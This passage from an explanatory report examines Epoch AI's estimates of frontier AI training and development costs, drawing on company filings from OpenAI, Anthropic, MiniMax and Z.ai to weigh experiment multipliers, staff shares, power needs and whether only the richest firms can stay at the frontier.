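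o3 probably cost OpenAI much less than GPT-4.5. Epoch assumed that the December 2024 preview of o3 had added between 1% and 30% to the compute of an existing model, presumably GPT-4o, which took 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4o would have cost $16 million to $80 million by Denain and Wu's formula, again at 35% utilization and $2 an hour. The reinforcement learning would have cost more per FLOP, and the released version of o3 may have used more of it than the preview. Even so, OpenAI seems to have got a better model than GPT-4.5 for less than the latter's $390 million. That gives OpenAI little reason to make its next pre-training run as large as it can afford.

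Building several models on one base also makes the final run harder to define. If a company pre-trains a model once and then releases three versions with different post-training, an estimate can assign the pre-training cost to the first version, divide it among the three, or count it in full for each. Denain and Wu count it once. Under any of these rules, the cost of a single release is a weaker guide to the developer's spending than it was in 2023.

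Experiments and customers compete for the same chips. OpenAI's final runs for all the models in Epoch's 2024 estimate cost roughly $500 million, a small part of what it spent on research computing. In a May 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla found that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the computing capacity to supply it. When customers are waiting, a longer training run has an opportunity cost that the rental price doesn't fully reflect.

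### The one-gigawatt run

Cottier and colleagues also projected that if the power used by frontier training runs kept growing at its past rate, a run would need about one gigawatt by 2029, roughly what a million American homes use.

Grok 4 appears to be somewhat ahead of this path. Epoch estimated that the run used 310 gigawatt-hours. Assuming it lasted three months, its average draw was about 140 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the power used for frontier training doubles each year. It has grown more slowly than compute because chips have become more efficient and runs have become longer. At that rate, power would rise from 140 megawatts in mid-2025 to a gigawatt in the spring of 2028, about a year earlier than the study projected.

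By mid-2026, Epoch listed the New Carlisle data center that Amazon runs for Anthropic at about 1.1 gigawatts, with a capital cost of $35 billion and the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. By November, the largest known site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, and has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3x a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolates that the leading machine in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts of power and $200 billion of hardware.

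A lack of hardware therefore doesn't explain why known training runs have cost less than a billion dollars. At $2 per H100-hour, a billion dollars buys 500 million hours, which Colossus 2 could deliver in two weeks and New Carlisle in a month. Colossus 2 could complete Grok 4's entire training run in about a week. But runs this short would take up the whole site, which the owners also need for experiments and customers, so a gigawatt data center can exist for years before anyone uses all of it for a single training run.

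## The cost of experiments and staff

Cottier and colleagues estimated development cost by adding the cost of experiments and research staff to that of the final training run. They did this for only four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, OPT-175B and Gemini Ultra) because it takes more work than their other two methods and requires a list of each model's contributors.

### How much computing goes to experiments

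The method multiplies the compute of the final run by a factor that covers experiments, failed attempts, fine-tuning and evaluation. Cottier and colleagues gave the factor a 90% interval of 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2.

Epoch AI's evidence came from models and reports of 2020 to 2022. OpenAI used 4.5 × 10²² FLOP to train smaller versions of GPT-3, about 14% as much as the main run. Counting only those models, total compute was 1.14 times that of the main run, and the true figure is almost certainly higher because this count leaves out failures and other experiments. BLOOM's developers used about 63% of their compute on smaller models, so their total was 2.7 times the final run. The developers of OPT-175B put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. One estimate for Meta's AI infrastructure put experimentation at half as much as training, which gives a factor of 1.5, but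 it counted retraining and some tuning as training.

The upper limit of 4x reflects the authors' judgment that a developer might plausibly need several large experiments before the main run. The median follows from the two limits because the authors assumed a log-normal distribution, whose median is the geometric mean of the limits (the square root of 1.2 × 4 is about 2.2). They had no direct evidence for GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra and applied the same range to both.

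### What the staff cost

Cottier and colleagues estimated staff costs by multiplying the number of contributors by the share of a full-time job each worked, annual pay, and the time from the first experiments to publication. They left out operations and data center employees.

For every model except Gemini Ultra, the authors guessed how much time each contributor spent on it. They assumed between 5% and 80% of a full-time job, with a median of 20%. For pay, they averaged data from two salary websites, levels.fyi and aipaygrad.es. Base salaries came to $140,000 to $160,000 a year, plus 25% to 40% for taxes and benefits. Equity (pay in company shares) added $35,000 to $490,000. The median total was $330,000.

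GPT-4 had 284 listed contributors. At the median values, they are equivalent to 57 full-time people costing $19 million a year, or nearly $40 million if the work took two years. Equity accounts for most of the uncertainty in pay, and Epoch AI warns that it is particularly hard to value for OpenAI in its early years.

| Share of development cost | With equity | Without equity |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
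| Hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

The 49% staff share is for Gemini Ultra, and it is probably too high. Google's own chips cost it relatively little, so staff make up a larger share of the total. If the hardware had cost twice as much, the staff share would have been about a third. The list of contributors is also very long, at 941 names. Epoch AI assumed that the 428 people listed simply as "Contributors" typically gave only about 1% of their time, which amounts to about four full-time people. Any serious overestimate therefore probably lies in the time assumed for the other 513.

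The staff share changed little between GPT-3 and GPT-4, even though the number of contributors rose from 25 to 284 and the hardware cost, including experiments, rose from $4 million to $90 million. The authors caution against extending this to later models. The estimates cover only four models and rely on many assumptions about pay and working time, so they are weak evidence that the share is stable.

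### What company accounts imply about experiments

Denain and Wu instead started with a company's total spending on R&D compute, meaning all the computing it uses to develop models, and estimated how much of this went to final training runs.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Total as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10x |
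| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4x |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8x |

The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch estimate. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, had to disclose their computing costs to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later, since a developer pays for a model's research months before releasing it. They then estimated the compute of each final training run and converted it to dollars using a range of rental prices and utilization rates.

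The totals are therefore much more certain than the shares. For MiniMax, much of the uncertainty comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% figure is a lower bound because the total still includes the research on Hailuo. For Z.ai, the total covers only computing bought from other companies and omits the cost of its own machines, so the true share may be lower than 12.3%.

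The published figures are also inconsistent in two places. Denain and Wu give a utilization of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix, and the lower range would make that stage about three times as expensive. Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company spending puts MiniMax's R&D compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025 alone. If that is right, the twelve-month total was more than $141 million and final runs made up a smaller share of it.

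Even so, all three multiples are at or above the top of the study's range, and OpenAI's is nearly five times the study's median. The 2.2x figure could still be right, because the study's factor covers the development of one model, while the company totals also include basic research, synthetic data and models that were never released. A fast-growing company also spends part of each year's budget on larger models for later years, and a one-quarter lag may not fully correct for that.

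The units also differ, since the study's factor is a ratio of compute and Denain and Wu's shares are of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they get fewer FLOP per dollar. If OpenAI's other research got half as many FLOP per dollar as its final runs, the 10x in spending would be less than 6x in compute.

The study's 2.2x multiple is suited to estimating the cost of developing one model when the developer already knows roughly how, while the company multiples are closer to the cost of running a laboratory that can keep producing new ones. Multiplying GPT-4's $40 million by OpenAI's 2024 ratio gives about $420 million, not far from the $500 million that the report on the Effective Altruism Forum derived from company spending. OpenAI's ratio may have been different in 2022, but the broader definition of cost could account for much of the gap between that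 report and the study.

### Anthropic's accounts and the staff share

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document required to sell shares to the public in the United States. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Its revenue was $16.286 billion and its operating loss was $693 million, so its operating costs were about $17 billion, including about $8 billion for things other than compute. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but most of that came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, which is unrelated to the cost of models.

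The compute figure includes both research and serving customers. Epoch AI's split for 2025, based on reporting by The Information, is $4.1 billion for training models and $2.7 billion for serving customers, so research took about 60% of the compute. These numbers are less reliable than the filing because they come from company projections that a news outlet obtained in December 2025.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development. Anthropic estimated that during the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, safety work used about 6% of its R&D compute and research driven by AI used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These figures don't give a separate share for final training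 runs, so they can't be used to check the study's multiplier.

Staff costs are easier to compare with the study, at least for the Chinese companies. The table uses Epoch AI's breakdown, which includes equity.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Staff | Staff as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 25% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 28% |
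| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | At most $2.9 billion | At most 41% |

Anthropic's $2.9 billion includes every cost other than compute, so its staff share was lower than 41%. The figures for all three companies cover sales and administrative staff as well as researchers.

Staff make up a smaller part of the Chinese companies' costs than the 29% to 49% in the study, but the figures count computing differently. MiniMax rents its computing and Z.ai appears to rent most of what it uses for research, while the study used amortized costs, which are about half as high as rental prices on average. Doubling the study's hardware and energy costs lowers its staff range to between 17% and 32%. The Chinese companies fit comfortably within that range, though they would be lower in it if employees who don't do research could be excluded.

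Only a rough test is possible for Anthropic in 2026. If Anthropic still used 60% of its compute for research, its R&D compute cost about $5.4 billion in the first half of the year. Staff would have had to cost $2.7 billion to make up a third of the combined total, or $5.4 billion to make up half. Both amounts are less than the $8 billion that Anthropic spent on everything besides compute.

The number of employees narrows down staff's share of the total. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives revenue of roughly $14 million per Anthropic employee in May 2026. Revenue in the second quarter was running at about $46 billion a year, which implies around 3,300 employees. The average employee would have had to cost $1.6 million a year for staff to make up a third of the total, and $3.3 million for staff to make up half.

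Equity could make up much of the lower figure. Tully (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic had an adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion before equity pay and some other charges. That is $2.3 billion above the operating result, which was a loss, or at most $1.4 million per employee a year. A staff share of a third is therefore possible, and likely if most of those charges were equity. A share of half looks too high, especially as this calculation treats every employee as a researcher.

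The share may also be falling. Leaving out equity and the other excluded charges, costs besides compute were 39% of Anthropic's total in the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted margin of 11%. Combined with You's estimate of nearly $10 billion for compute, those figures put other costs at about a third of the total. Some of the drop may come from serving more customers, which raises the compute bill but not the cost of development.

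### Whether only the richest can stay at the frontier

In places, Cottier and colleagues stated their conclusion about well-funded organizations more strongly, referring to only the largest companies and government institutions. They thought having so few developers might make it easier to coordinate on responsible development, but worried about a lack of public oversight and a narrower range of perspectives, especially from universities.

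Annual spending on research computing supports this claim better than the price of a final run does. Many companies could find $160 million for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but far fewer could spend $5 billion on research computing in a year, as OpenAI did in 2024, or $4.1 billion, as Anthropic did in 2025. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute for all purposes in 2026. It counts five laboratories, none owned by a government, at the frontier of computing power at the end of 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI.

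A frontier AI company also has to commit to spending years ahead. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts Anthropic's commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion. Tully counts $630 billion across seven contracts, 70% of it non-cancellable, and Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion. The totals differ partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts during 2026 and it isn't obvious which ones to include. All of them far exceed the cash Anthropic has in the bank. Its main suppliers (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) are also its competitors, and Forlini notes the risk that they will put their own needs first when chips are scarce. A newcomer would have the same problem and less bargaining power.

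Anthropic's history counts against the stronger version of the claim. The company spent only $433 million on compute in 2023, and grew to its present scale by raising money from investors and then selling its models. According to Mowshowitz, it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth in frontier compute. So a developer doesn't have to start out as one of the largest companies, as long as investors believe it can become one.

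A more serious objection is that a company can stay close to the frontier without paying to explore it. Denain and Wu argue that if most of the spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor that learns the answer can get similar results for much less. It can read publications, pick up rumors, study how a leading model behaves or train on that model's output (distillation). Knowing that something is possible also saves much wasted effort. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than 5% of what OpenAI had spent on R&D compute in 2024.

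If this argument is right, followers should need fewer experiments and use a larger share of their research compute for final runs. MiniMax fits, with the highest share of the three companies. Anthropic has accused it of distilling Claude by extracting over 13 million exchanges. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the matter.

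The best-known example of a cheap model is DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024. DeepSeek reported in its technical report that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. GPT-4 cost $78 million on the comparable measure, cloud-price cost. DeepSeek said its figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments on the model's architecture, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes staff and the price of buying the chips.

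Comparing $5.6 million with OpenAI's $5 billion therefore compares one final run with a year of research. At MiniMax's and Z.ai's ratios, a final run of that size would go with $25 million to $45 million of research computing. DeepSeek's own ratio could be quite different, but this illustration suggests that following the leading American companies costs several times the advertised $5.6 million and still very little compared with what those companies spend.

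Companies that follow the leaders are still losing money, though. In Epoch AI's breakdown, MiniMax had revenue of $53 million and expenses of $314 million in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai had revenue of $27 million and expenses of $312 million in six months. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI. The study's claim holds up well for companies that want to lead and much less well for those content to be somewhat behind, but even those companies have needed investors willing to cover large losses.
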